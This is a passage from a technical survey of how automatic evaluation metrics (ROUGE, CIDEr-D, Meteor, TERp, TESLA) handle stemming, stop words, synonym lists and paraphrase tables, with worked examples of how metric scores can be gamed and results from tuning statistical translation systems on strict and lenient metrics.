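Lin had found much the same in his original tests of ROUGE. His tables have three columns, for the original text, the stemmed text and the text without stop words. In slides for a workshop talk, Lin (2004) specified that the third condition includes stemming as well, so the difference between the second and third columns is due to stop words alone. For 100-word summaries of several documents, with a single reference, ROUGE-1 correlated with human ratings as follows:

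| Year of the data | Original | Stemmed | Stemmed, no stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 2002 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2003 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Stemming helped in one year out of three, and dropping stop words helped every time except on the two sets of ten-word summaries in Lin's data. There, it reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.49 for summaries of several documents and from 0.95 to 0.90 for summaries of a single document. The larger drop comes from only six systems, but ten words may also be too few for a scorer to discard any.

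All these correlations come from ordinary summarisers, and none of the data tests resistance to gaming. Precision has at least one direct result in its favour, because it exposed Sjöbergh's summaries, but removing stop words is supported only by an argument. Removing them takes away the easiest matches, which would hurt a summariser that relies on frequent words. But a system under a byte limit could then leave out every *the* and *of* without losing score, just as Sjöbergh's left out endings, and fill the space with nouns. Many stop word lists also include *not*, so the scorer may ignore the word that reverses a sentence's meaning.

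### CIDEr's weights

CIDEr, the caption metric, reduces the credit for common words gradually instead of deleting them from a list. In its first version, Vedantam and colleagues stemmed every word and then gave each n-gram a weight by a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). For the k-th n-gram in a sentence s,

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_{l} h_l(s)} \; \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

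Here h counts how often an n-gram occurs in the sentence, |I| is the number of images in the dataset, and d is the number of images for which at least one reference contains the n-gram. In a set of 1,000 images, a word that appears in the references for every image gets no weight, because the logarithm is 0. The logarithm is 0.7 for a word that appears in the references for 500 images, and 4.6 for one that appears in the references for only ten.

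The weights of all the n-grams of length n form a vector, a list of numbers with one place for each n-gram. CIDEr compares the candidate's vector with that of each reference by the cosine of the angle between them, and averages over the m references:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The numerator sums the products of each n-gram's two weights, so only shared n-grams contribute. The denominator contains the lengths of the two vectors, which grow with unmatched words on either side, so the cosine reflects both precision and recall. The final score is the average for n from 1 to 4. When Vedantam and colleagues gave all n-grams equal rarity weights, agreement with human judgments fell significantly.

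However, the cosine depends on the proportions of the words, not their number, so a captioner can reduce the effect of doubtful words by repeating one that is probably correct. Suppose the reference contains *fishing* and *boat*, with rarity weights of 4 and 3, and the candidate contains *boat* and the wrong word *kayak*, which also has a weight of 3. The cosine for single words is 0.42. If the candidate contains *boat* three times, the cosine rises to 0.57, because the mistake now makes up a smaller part of the vector.

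### Three changes against gaming

CIDEr-D is the version that Vedantam and colleagues designed to resist gaming:

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \; \frac{\min\left(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\right)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The factor of 10 only brings the scores into the same range as other metrics. The metric also no longer stems words, a substantive change that doesn't appear in the formula.

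The exponential is a Gaussian penalty on the difference in length l between candidate and reference, with σ set to 6. A difference of three words lowers the score by 12%, six words by 39% and twelve words by 86%, whether the candidate is too long or too short. Vedantam and colleagues recognised that this penalty alone could still be gamed, because a system with too short a caption could repeat words it was confident about until it reached the right length. The minimum in the numerator removes the gain from repetition by clipping the counts, as BLEU does. In the *boat* example, the repetitions still lengthen the candidate's vector in the denominator, so they now lower the score.

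The evidence for the three changes is uneven. Vedantam and colleagues added the length penalty because they had observed that some long, repetitive sentences scored high. They added clipping because they foresaw a way around the penalty. Their only stated reason for removing stemming is to ensure the correct forms of words. They show no caption that gained from a wrong ending and no system that learned to produce one, so the removal was a precaution. Chen and colleagues, who adopted CIDEr-D for the COCO caption server, name clipping and the length penalty as the defences against gaming and mention the lack of stemming separately.

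The rank correlation of 0.94 between CIDEr and CIDEr-D suggests that the three changes together change rankings little on ordinary text, but it doesn't settle whether removing stemming was necessary. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate the correlation with 48 descriptions that people wrote for one photograph. People rarely get verb endings wrong, so stemming would hide few errors in such a set.

Scoring without stemming can also give less credit to a correct verb form, as the same 48 descriptions show. Of the 48 people who described the photograph of a man fishing from a canoe, 35 wrote *fishing* and six wrote *fishes*. With stemming, the verb in *A man fishes in a canoe in an empty lake* matches 40 of the other 47 descriptions, and basic CIDEr ranks the sentence fifth. Without stemming, the verb matches only five. Many later captioners were trained on CIDEr-D, which doesn't stem words. This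 training discourages *\*a man fish*, but it also favors *fishing* over the equally correct *fishes*.

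## Synonym lists and paraphrase tables: how they match and what they reward

Stemming can match *fishes* with *fishing*, but matching *little* with *small* requires a list of synonyms. Meteor uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and a much larger table of paraphrases that a program extracted from translated texts. Both pair some words that are interchangeable only in certain sentences, and Meteor matches them without checking the context.

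### How Meteor scores a sentence

The version that Denkowski and Lavie set out in *Meteor 1.3* (2011) begins by collecting every possible match between candidate and reference. It has four matchers:

- The exact matcher accepts identical words.
- The stem matcher accepts words with the same stem.
- The synonym matcher accepts words that appear together in any synonym set in WordNet.
- The paraphrase matcher accepts phrases that the paraphrase table lists as a pair.

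Several of these matches may involve the same word, so Meteor selects a set of matches, called the alignment, using four rules in order of importance. First, each word can be in at most one match. Second, the alignment should cover as many words as possible. Third, it should have as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matches in the same order in both sentences. Fourth, if there is still a tie, Meteor prefers the alignment whose matched words are at the most similar positions in the two sentences. None of these rules favours an exact match over a lenient one.

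Lenient matches get less credit when Meteor computes precision:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i\left(\delta\, m_i(h_c) + (1-\delta)\, m_i(h_f)\right)}{\delta\,|h_c| + (1-\delta)\,|h_f|}$$

Here w is the weight of a matcher and m is the number of words it covers. The candidate's words fall into content words (h with subscript c) and function words (subscript f), which for English are 93 very common words and punctuation marks. A δ above 0.5 makes content words count for more. Recall R is the same fraction computed on the reference. The rest of the calculation is

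$$F = \frac{P\,R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}, \qquad Pen = \gamma\left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{Score} = (1 - Pen)\,F$$

where ch is the number of chunks and m the number of matched words, averaged over the two sentences. Pen is the fragmentation penalty, which lowers the score when the matching words are scattered or out of order.

Denkowski and Lavie published four settings for English. An exact match has a weight of 1 in all of them, and the other weights vary:

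| Setting | Stem | Synonym | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Adequacy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| H-TER | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Tuning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Denkowski and Lavie fitted the Ranking, Adequacy and H-TER settings to human data. Ranking was fitted to judgments of which translation is better, Adequacy to ratings of how much of the meaning survives, and H-TER to the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a person's corrected version. Fixing a wrong word ending counts as an edit, which explains the low weight for stems in the H-TER setting. The weights therefore reflect how reliable each kind of match was in the output of existing systems. For Tuning, the setting used to optimise a translation system, Denkowski and Lavie deliberately chose balanced values (α, γ and δ are 0.5 and β is 1).

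A short pair is easy to score by hand with the Tuning setting. The reference is again *a man is fishing from a small boat* and the candidate is *one person fishes from a little boat*. This example assumes that WordNet lists *little* and *small* as synonyms and that the paraphrase table adds no matches.

| | Exact matcher only | All matchers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | *from*, *a*, *boat* | the same, plus *fishes* and *little* at half credit |
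| Precision | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Recall | 3/8 | 4/8 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chunks / matched words | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Penalty | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.27 | 0.48 |

More than half of the gain comes from the smaller penalty. The penalty counts matched words without their weights, so a half-credit match joins two chunks as well as an exact one does. This makes synonyms worth more than their weight suggests. The candidate scores 0.48 with *little*, but would score 0.35 with *wooden* and 0.54 with *small*. So *little* adds about two thirds of what the exact word would, although its weight is a half.

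### Where false matches enter

WordNet has a separate synonym set for each sense of a word, but the synonym matcher accepts any two words that share a set. Suppose *boat* and *sauceboat* share the set for a dish that holds gravy. Then *one person fishes from a little sauceboat* scores 0.42, while the sensible *one person fishes from a little dinghy* scores only 0.35 if no list pairs *dinghy* with *boat*. The two words are not synonyms, because a dinghy is a kind of boat. *METEOR-WSD* (Apidianaki and Marie, 2015) shows a real case in which the matcher wrongly paired *sound* with *voice*. The matcher also ignores part of speech, so two words used as adjectives can match because they are synonyms as verbs.

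The paraphrase table has more sources of error because no person compiled it. The method behind it comes from Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005), in *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, who used a second language as a pivot. In their collection of German and English texts, *unter Kontrolle* corresponds to *under control* in one sentence and to *in check* in another, so the method treats the two English phrases as paraphrases. The probability that a phrase e₂ paraphrases e₁ is a sum over all the foreign phrases f that link them:

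$$P(e_2 \mid e_1) = \sum_f P(f \mid e_1)\, P(e_2 \mid f)$$

This method produces false paraphrases if the software misaligns the two languages or if the foreign phrase has two meanings. For example, pivoting through Spanish *banco* would pair *bank* with *bench*.

Bannard and Callison-Burch tested the method on 46 English phrases. They substituted the most probable paraphrase of each phrase into sentences that had contained the original, then asked two native speakers whether each new sentence kept the meaning and was grammatical. With automatic alignments, 64.5% of the results had the right meaning, but only 48.9% were also grammatical. When the researchers corrected the alignments by hand, these figures rose to 84.7% and 74.9%. When they kept the automatic alignments but allowed only paraphrases that shared the German phrase used in the test sentence, which keeps the sense fixed, 57.0%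 were right in both respects. Bad alignment therefore seems to have been a larger problem than ambiguity, though both contributed. Other paraphrases failed mainly on grammar, as in *This situation is slow down in terms of security*.

Denkowski and Lavie (2010) built Meteor's tables this way in *METEOR-NEXT and the METEOR Paraphrase Tables*, using larger collections and German, Spanish and French as pivots for English. They dropped low-probability pairs, phrases with punctuation and phrases of only common words, which left 6.24 million English pairs. For version 1.3 they also removed every pair in which one phrase contains the other, such as *small boat* and *boat*, leaving 5.27 million. That filter removes one kind of noise but would keep the pair *bank* and *bench*.

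Denkowski and Lavie conceded that the tables contain some inaccurate pairs and some that depend heavily on context, but they thought this did little harm. A system gets credit for a spurious pair only if it makes a mistake that matches an obscure paraphrase of something in the reference. Most of the matches they saw in real output were valid. Meteor reproduced 62.9% of human preferences between English translations with the table and 61.9% without it, on the same data they had used to set the parameters.

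Their argument concerns systems not optimised for the metric. Part of it still holds for optimised systems, because a system without access to the reference can't target an obscure pair. The false matches worth exploiting are therefore those that occur often or that a system can produce from its input alone.

### TERp and TESLA-M

Other metrics use similar lists in different formulas. TERp, which Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?*, adds up the cost of the edits that separate the candidate from the reference, so a lower score is better. The edits include inserting, deleting, replacing and moving words. TERp also allows stem matches, synonym matches and the substitution of phrases from a pivot table. Snover and colleagues fitted the costs to three kinds of human judgment:

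| Fitted to | Extra word | Missing word | Wrong word | Stem match | Synonym match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (adequacy) | 0.18 | 1.42 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluency | 0.12 | 1.37 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Human edits (HTER) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Fitting the metric's penalties to ratings of meaning or fluency made a synonym count as much as the exact word, but fitting them to human edits meant a synonym was penalized almost as heavily as leaving the word out. This difference may come partly from the translations, since the ones with edit counts were from newer and better systems.

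The penalties also affect how much a system can gain by padding a translation. Adding a doubtful word avoids the penalty for a missing word if it matches and incurs the penalty for an extra word if it doesn't. With the penalties set for meaning, the addition improves the expected score once its chance of matching exceeds 0.18/(0.18 + 1.42), or 11%. With those set for human edits, the threshold is about 53%. Snover and colleagues warned that features that make a metric good for evaluating finished output could make it poor for tuning.

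They also looked at the pairs in their phrase table that should have been the most reliable, those with an estimated probability above 0.9. These included good paraphrases, such as *army roadblock* with *military barrier*, but also *my parents* with *my father*, and *recall one* with *deported*. Relatively few pairs were completely unrelated, and TERp rarely used them. When the researchers left the probabilities out of the formula, the correlation with human ratings of single sentences stayed at 0.787. A designer therefore can't rely on the probabilities to separate good pairs from bad ones.

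TESLA-M, from Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2010), in *TESLA*, gives partial credit even to unrelated words. Two forms of the same word get a similarity of 1. For any other two words, the similarity is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a + b)$$

where a is 1 if the words share a WordNet set and b is 1 if they have the same part of speech. Two nouns from one synonym set therefore get full credit, and two unrelated nouns get 0.5. TESLA-M computes an F-measure with this similarity for single words, pairs and triples, and three more that compare nothing but parts of speech. The score is the average of all six.

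TESLA-M can give a high score to a sentence that has the right grammatical pattern but the wrong content. *A dog is barking at a large house* has the same sequence of parts of speech as *a man is fishing from a small boat*. Its three grammatical F-measures are 1 and the other three are at least 0.5, so its score is at least 0.75. This matters little when TESLA-M compares several translations of one sentence, because the correct nouns still score higher than the wrong ones. But a system can get much of the score without conveying the content. In *TESLA at WMT 2011*, Dahlmeier, Liu and Ng (2011) added a variant that also compares phrases through a pivot language and gives credit based on how much their translations overlap.

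### What pays when the reference is unknown

If a system knew the reference, false matches would give it no reason to choose a wrong word. Copying the reference's own word earns full credit, and a synonym earns at most as much. But a system has to choose its words before it sees the reference, so optimisation favours the word with the highest expected credit. Let p(w) be the probability that the reference has the word w in a certain place, N(w) the set of other words that the list pairs with w, and s the credit for a synonym. Then the expected credit is

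$$E(w) = p(w) + s\sum_{v \in N(w)} p(v)$$

Suppose a system is translating a remark about a shop and can't tell whether the foreign word means closed or nearby. The reference might be *the shop is shut now* (probability 0.40), *the shop is close now* (0.35) or *the shop is near now* (0.25). The synonym list pairs *close* with *shut*, as verbs, and with *near*, as adjectives, but doesn't pair *shut* with *near*. The probabilities and the list are invented, but the last three columns use synonym weights from actual versions of Meteor. The last column gives synonyms full credit, as Meteor did in 2007, when it simply counted matched words (Lavie and Agarwal, 2007, *Meteor*).

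| Word | Exact matching | s = 0.5 (Tuning) | s = 0.8 (Ranking) | s = 1 (2007 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *shut* | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| *close* | 0.35 | 0.675 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| *near* | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Exact matching favours *shut*, the most probable word. All three lenient settings favour *close*, because it is the only word that the list pairs with both of the others. If a synonym match earns credit s, the two words tie when 0.40 + 0.35s = 0.35 + 0.65s, so *close* wins once s exceeds 1/6. With full credit, *close* always gets the maximum score because it matches every possible reference.

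In this case the change happens to be an improvement. Readers will take *the shop is close now* to mean that the shop is nearby, which has a 0.60 probability of being right, compared with 0.40 for *shut*. Exact matching undervalued the more likely meaning because it was split between two words. *Close* also gets undeserved credit from the references that say *shut*, but it would deserve the top score even without that credit.

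The undeserved credit decides the outcome if the reference is instead *shut* with probability 0.60, *close* with 0.10 and *near* with 0.30. *Shut* is then right 60% of the time and *close* only 40%. At a synonym credit of 0.8, however, the expected credit is 0.68 for *shut* and 0.82 for *close*. A system optimised for this metric would therefore write *close*, whereas one optimised for exact matching would write *shut*, the better word.

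A lower synonym credit gives some protection, but Meteor's fragmentation penalty weakens it. In the second example, *close* overtakes *shut* only when s exceeds 0.625, so the weight of 0.5 in the Tuning setting should preserve the right choice before the penalty is applied. Under the full formula, a candidate for the five-word sentence about the shop scores 0.90 if the disputed word matches exactly, 0.81 if it matches as a synonym and 0.60 if it doesn't match. The expected score is then higher for the ambiguous word, at 0.82 for *close* compared with 0.80 for *shut*.

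It is unclear how often a real system faces such a choice. The choice arises only when the system can't determine which of two meanings is right and a single word is on the lists for both. Words with many senses are the most likely to be on both lists because they belong to many synonym sets. Usually, though, the rest of the sentence settles the meaning, and the only uncertainty is which of several equally good words the translator used.

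In that more common case leniency is harmless and even useful. Suppose that translators split 70 to 30 between *film* and *movie*, as people did between *small boat* and *little boat* in the earlier example, and that the list pairs the two. Exact matching gives *film* an advantage of 0.40 in expected credit. With synonym credit the advantage is

$$(0.7 + 0.3s) - (0.3 + 0.7s) = 0.4\,(1 - s)$$

which is 0.20 at a credit of 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.8. The cost of varying the wording as people do, compared with always writing *film*, falls from 0.12 per word under exact matching to 0.024 at a credit of 0.8. Leniency thus weakens the pressure to copy the usual wording.

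As long as s, the credit for a synonym match, is below 1, *film* scores slightly higher than *movie*. If the two words really are equally good, this is a flaw, because it still pushes the system towards the more common one. However, an exact match is the safest evidence that a word is right, since it doesn't depend on a list. At full credit, the metric scores *film* and *movie* the same, but it also scores false synonyms on the list the same as true ones. A designer who doesn't trust the list has to accept that the metric will still favour the usual wording somewhat.

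### Tests of false matches

Few studies have tested directly what false matches do to a metric, and those few all used the output of ordinary systems. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Czech. Barančíková (2014), in *Parmesan*, scored translations from English into Czech with Meteor while restricting the pairs it could accept. These are the correlations with human rankings for three years of the WMT competition:

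| Pairs accepted besides exact matches | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase table | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.963 |
| Only pairs of single words | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.967 |
| Only inflected forms of the same word | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.968 |
| Only different words of the same part of speech | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.970 |
| Synonyms from the Czech WordNet | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.973 |
| None | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.973 |

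Meteor did better without its paraphrase table in all three years, though the differences are small and rest on 13, 12 and 10 systems. Barančíková blames noise, above all in the pairs of longer phrases, but her own figures suggest that inflected forms caused most of the drop in correlation. Accepting only those forms lowers it almost as much as using the full table, while accepting pairs of different words lowers it little or not at all. Czech marks case and gender with endings, so a metric that accepts any form of a word misses real errors.

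The Czech table also lists some English words as paraphrases of their Czech translations, such as *wheat* and *pšenice*. When the source text is English, a system can leave *wheat* untranslated and still get credit whenever the reference has *pšenice*. A system could exploit this false match without guessing the reference, just by copying its input. The correct Czech word would score higher, but copying still gets some credit for a word the system can't translate. Barančíková doesn't report a system that learned to do this.

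She proposed rewriting the reference instead of accepting loose matches. Her program replaces a word in the reference with a synonym from the candidate, corrects the grammar and then scores with exact matching. This raised the correlation to 0.951 for 2012 and 0.915 for 2013. For 2014 it was 0.968, slightly lower than for exact matching with the original references. Because each accepted synonym counts as an exact match, a false pair would get full credit. An earlier method by Kauchak and Barzilay accepted a WordNet synonym only if it fit the surrounding words in the reference. Such a check would probably reject *sauceboat* after *fishing from a small*, but *close* does fit in *the shop is … now*.

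For English synonyms, the tests show much smaller effects. Apidianaki and Marie used a program to identify the sense of each word in the reference, and allowed Meteor to use only the WordNet synonyms for that sense. This stopped Meteor from matching *sound* with *voice*. For single sentences, the correlation with human judgments rose by 0.001 to 0.004 for four of the five source languages and fell by 0.004 for Czech. Without the paraphrase table, the sense check lowered the correlation for four of the five, partly because the program sometimes chose the wrong sense and blocked a good match. In one sentence it labeled *carrying* with the transport sense, and only the paraphrase table restored the match with *conducting*.

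*Alignment-based sense selection in METEOR and the RATATOUILLE recipe* (Marie and Apidianaki, 2015) identified each word's sense from the corresponding word in the source text. The average correlation for single sentences translated into English rose from 0.338 to 0.339. Either wrong-sense matches are rare in ordinary translations, or errors in identifying the sense cancelled most of the benefit of removing them.

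These small effects don't rule out larger ones when a system is optimised for the metric. In their first paper, Apidianaki and Marie planned to tune a translation system on Meteor with the sense check, and expected this to produce better translations than tuning without it. Their follow-up paper doesn't include this experiment.

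## Translation systems tuned on strict and lenient metrics

Apidianaki and Marie never reported tuning a system on their version of Meteor, but other researchers had already tuned systems on lenient metrics. Those researchers mostly wanted to know whether a metric that agrees better with human judgments is also better to tune on. These experiments, from 2010 and 2011, used statistical translation systems, which neural systems have since replaced. Statistical systems are convenient for testing this because a developer can change the metric and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

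### How minimum error rate training works

A statistical translation system combines the scores of several models. One of them may rate how well the phrases correspond to the source, for example, and another how fluent the English is. For a source sentence f, the system outputs the candidate e with the highest weighted sum:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, h_k(e, f)$$

Here the h are the models' scores and the λ are their weights. Tuning means choosing the weights. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed the standard method of those years, minimum error rate training (MERT). The system first lists its best candidates for every sentence of a development set, often a few hundred per sentence. MERT then varies the weights along one direction at a time. Suppose t is the weight on the number of words, and the other models together give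 *a man is fishing in a boat* a score of −5.0 and *a man is fishing from a small boat* a score of −5.4. The totals are −5.0 + 7t and −5.4 + 8t, so the longer sentence wins once t exceeds 0.4. The metric's score can change only at such crossing points, so MERT finds them for all the sentences, computes the metric once for each interval between them and keeps the best interval. The system translates the development set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists and repeats the search until the weights settle.

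MERT adjusts only a few weights, which apply to every sentence alike. It can easily make all the output longer, shorter or more fluent, but it can't make the system write *close* instead of *shut* in one particular sentence unless one of the models happens to give such words higher scores. This limits how far a tuned system can exploit a false match between two listed synonyms.

### Adding synonyms to an edit-distance metric

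Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) made the broadest comparison in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They tuned a Chinese-English system, which had 14 weights, and an Arabic-English system, which had 16, on many metrics, then scored each tuned system on all of them.

Three of these metrics count edits, so lower scores are better. Word error rate (WER) counts inserted, deleted and replaced words. Translation edit rate (TER) also counts moving a block of words as one edit. TERp is the lenient version of TER, so comparing tuning on TER with tuning on TERp is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of leniency.

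| Tuned on | Chinese: TER | TERp | BLEU-4 | Arabic: TER | TERp | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 71.85 | 72.34 | 29.88 | 43.44 | 56.13 | 45.51 |
| TER | 71.33 | 71.70 | 28.81 | 43.36 | 56.12 | 45.55 |
| TERp | 71.76 | 72.16 | 28.32 | 43.36 | 55.92 | 45.35 |
| BLEU-4 | 76.75 | 77.25 | 31.80 | 45.25 | 59.83 | 46.05 |

On Chinese, the system tuned on TER got a better TERp score than the system tuned on TERp itself. On Arabic, the system tuned on TERp did better by 0.20 points. Both differences are small compared with the noise in MERT. When Cer and colleagues tuned the Chinese system on TERp five times from different starting points, its TERp scores had a standard deviation of 1.31.

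More lenient matches would lower a system's TERp score relative to its TER score, so the gap between the two gives a rough idea of whether tuning on TERp produced more of them. On Chinese, the gap was 0.37 for the TER-tuned system and 0.40 for the TERp-tuned one, which shows no sign of more lenient matching. On Arabic, the gap narrowed from 12.76 to 12.56. It is so large there because the two metrics treat punctuation and spacing differently. Tuning on TERp apparently did very little to make the systems use listed synonyms, whether good or bad.

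Both test sets had several references per sentence, which may have reduced the effect. If one reference has *small boat* and another has *little boat*, exact matching already accepts both, so a synonym list adds less.

Cer and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare translations of 200 sentences for each pair of systems they tested. The workers saw one reference translation, and three votes were combined for each sentence. The pairs included WER and TERp, but not TER and TERp. People chose the WER-tuned translation over the TERp-tuned one 51.5% of the time for both Chinese and Arabic. With 200 sentences the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so neither result is distinguishable from an even split. Tuning on TERpA, a version of TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgments, did no better than tuning on plain TERp. People preferred the TERpA-tuned output 50.5%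 of the time, although tuning on TERpA took 393 hours, compared with 24 for BLEU.

On Chinese, people preferred BLEU tuning to TERp tuning 57.5% of the time, a statistically significant difference. On Arabic, they preferred TERp tuning 51% to 49%, which was not statistically significant. TERp agrees with human judgments of finished translations better than BLEU does, so Cer and colleagues took the Chinese result as evidence against an assumption they quote from Och, that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality".

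TERp's weakness as a tuning target probably comes more from its use of edit distance than from its leniency. Tuning on WER, which also uses edit distance but accepts only exact matches, likewise lowered BLEU scores and gave unstable results from run to run. A balanced version of Meteor, which accepts stems and synonyms, gave the most stable results in the study.

### Why padding pays when recall counts for more

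Tuning on Meteor produced much larger effects, which varied mostly with one parameter, the recall weight. Denkowski and Lavie tuned an Urdu-English system on each of the four English settings of Meteor 1.3, and on BLEU, TER and a combination of the two. The development set had one reference per sentence. They ran the tuning three times for each metric and averaged the results on two test sets, newswire and weblogs. In the table, the recall weight is α in Meteor's formula, where 0.5 gives recall and precision equal importance.

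| Tuned on | Recall weight | Newswire: BLEU | TER | Weblogs: BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor, Ranking | 0.85 | 19.28 | 94.64 | 14.34 | 98.86 |
| Meteor, Adequacy | 0.75 | 22.86 | 77.27 | 16.76 | 81.63 |
| Meteor, Tuning | 0.50 | 24.89 | 69.54 | 18.07 | 73.83 |
| Meteor, H-TER | 0.40 | 25.23 | 66.71 | 18.12 | 70.47 |
| BLEU | – | 23.67 | 72.48 | 17.10 | 76.28 |
| TER and BLEU combined | – | 26.25 | 61.66 | 18.14 | 65.77 |

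A TER of 94.64 means turning the output into the reference would take almost as many edits as the reference has words. Padding would produce a high score like this because each surplus word adds a deletion, but Denkowski and Lavie don't report the output's length.

Padding pays under the Ranking setting because of how Meteor combines precision and recall. Leave aside word order and the different weights for different kinds of words. If m words match, the candidate has c words and the reference has r, then precision is m/c, recall is m/r and Meteor's F simplifies to

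$$F = \frac{m}{\alpha r + (1-\alpha)\, c}$$

With a recall weight of 0.85, the candidate's length makes up only 15% of the weight in the denominator. Suppose the reference has ten words, and compare a translation of the right length with one that is twice as long but catches two more of the reference's words:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F at α = 0.85 | F at α = 0.5 | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
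| 10 words, 7 matches | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 20 words, 9 matches | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 110 |

The Ranking weight favours the padded translation and the balanced weight favours the other one. (The TER column assumes that the matching words are in the right order.)

The same formula shows when a single extra word is worth adding. If the word has a probability q of matching, it raises the expected score when

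$$q > (1-\alpha)\,F$$

For a translation with an F of 0.70, adding a word raises the expected F if the word's chance of being right is above 35% at the balanced weight, or above 10.5% at the Ranking weight. A system tuned for Ranking can therefore gain by adding words that are probably wrong. TERp uses a very different formula, but its edit costs fitted to ratings of meaning give almost the same threshold, 11%.

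Lenient matching can make padding more attractive, because a doubtful word has more ways to match. Suppose a word has an 8% chance of matching exactly and a further 6% chance of matching as a synonym, at a credit of 0.8. Its expected credit is 0.08 under exact matching and 0.128 with synonyms. At the Ranking weight, the word is worth adding only if synonyms count, while at the balanced weight it isn't worth adding in either case.

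All four Meteor settings have their lenient matchers switched on, so leniency alone can't explain why their results differ so much. On both test sets, every increase in the recall weight comes with lower BLEU and higher TER. The credits for stems, synonyms and paraphrases don't follow this order. The H-TER setting gives synonyms and paraphrases the same credit as the Adequacy setting, but it led to far better scores. The four settings also differ in other parameters, so they are weak evidence for any single cause.

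Cer and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they changed only the recall weight. They used an older version of Meteor that matched stems and synonyms but had no paraphrase table, and they kept the same synonym list throughout. On Chinese, reducing the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 lowered the tuned system's TER from 84.74 to 74.94 and raised its BLEU-4 from 30.04 to 31.98, slightly above the score from tuning on BLEU-4 itself. On Arabic, people preferred BLEU tuning to tuning on Meteor with a recall weight of 0.95 by 62% to 38%. With the weight at 0.5, the preference for BLEU tuning fell to 50.5%.

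The effect on human preferences was smaller than the effect on scores, however. When people compared the two Arabic outputs directly, they chose the balanced version 54% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. On Chinese, they slightly preferred the version with a weight of 0.8 to the one tuned on BLEU, but this wasn't significant either. A large rise in TER therefore doesn't always mean an equally large loss of quality. No one judged Denkowski and Lavie's own outputs.

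The weight of 0.85 came from human rankings of translations, yet it makes a bad target for tuning. Denkowski and Lavie attribute this to the sample of translations, which came mostly from systems tuned on BLEU. Tuning on BLEU discourages padding, since surplus words lower BLEU's precision. In a sample without padded translations, rewarding recall helps identify those that leave something out, and the drawback of ignoring surplus words doesn't show.

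Denkowski and Lavie designed their Tuning setting to avoid this bias and described it as much less susceptible to gaming. Tuning with it gave better scores than tuning with BLEU on BLEU, TER and an earlier version of Meteor. But tuning with a combination of TER and BLEU, which accepts only exact matches, gave even better BLEU and TER scores, so the experiment gives no particular reason to credit the synonyms and paraphrases for the improvement. Stanojević and Sima’an (2015) later included a technique for choosing their metric's parameters so that tuning would not lead to gaming.

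### People compare the tuned systems

In 2011 the organisers of WMT invited metric developers to a pilot competition to learn whether better metrics would give visibly better translations (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011, *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). They gave every team the same Urdu-English system and development set, with four references per sentence. Each team tuned the system's weights on its own metric, and human judges then compared translations of 883 test sentences. The organisers added two systems tuned on BLEU, one with all four references and one with a single reference. The last column below is what remains after subtracting wins and ties.

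| Tuned on | Won or tied | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| BLEU, one reference | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Meteor, Tuning | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| TESLA-F | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| ROSE | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

TESLA-F, the fullest version of TESLA, compares words and phrases leniently, adds a language model's score for the candidate's fluency, and combines these scores with weights learned from human rankings. Tuning on TESLA-F won as often as tuning on BLEU but lost more often. The difference was clearer in direct comparisons between the two, where judges preferred BLEU tuning 32% of the time and TESLA-F tuning 19%, and called the rest ties.

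Tuning on Meteor and tuning on BLEU gave almost indistinguishable results. Judges preferred Meteor tuning in 11% of comparisons, BLEU tuning in 9% and neither in 80%. The Meteor team had used the metric's balanced Tuning setting, which limits the weight on recall. With that setting, tuning on a lenient metric avoided the padded output of the Ranking setting but produced no improvement that people could see.

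The system tuned on ROSE, a metric from the University of Sheffield, produced long and faulty translations, possibly because of a programming error. Every other system beat it at least 93% of the time, which raised all their win rates.

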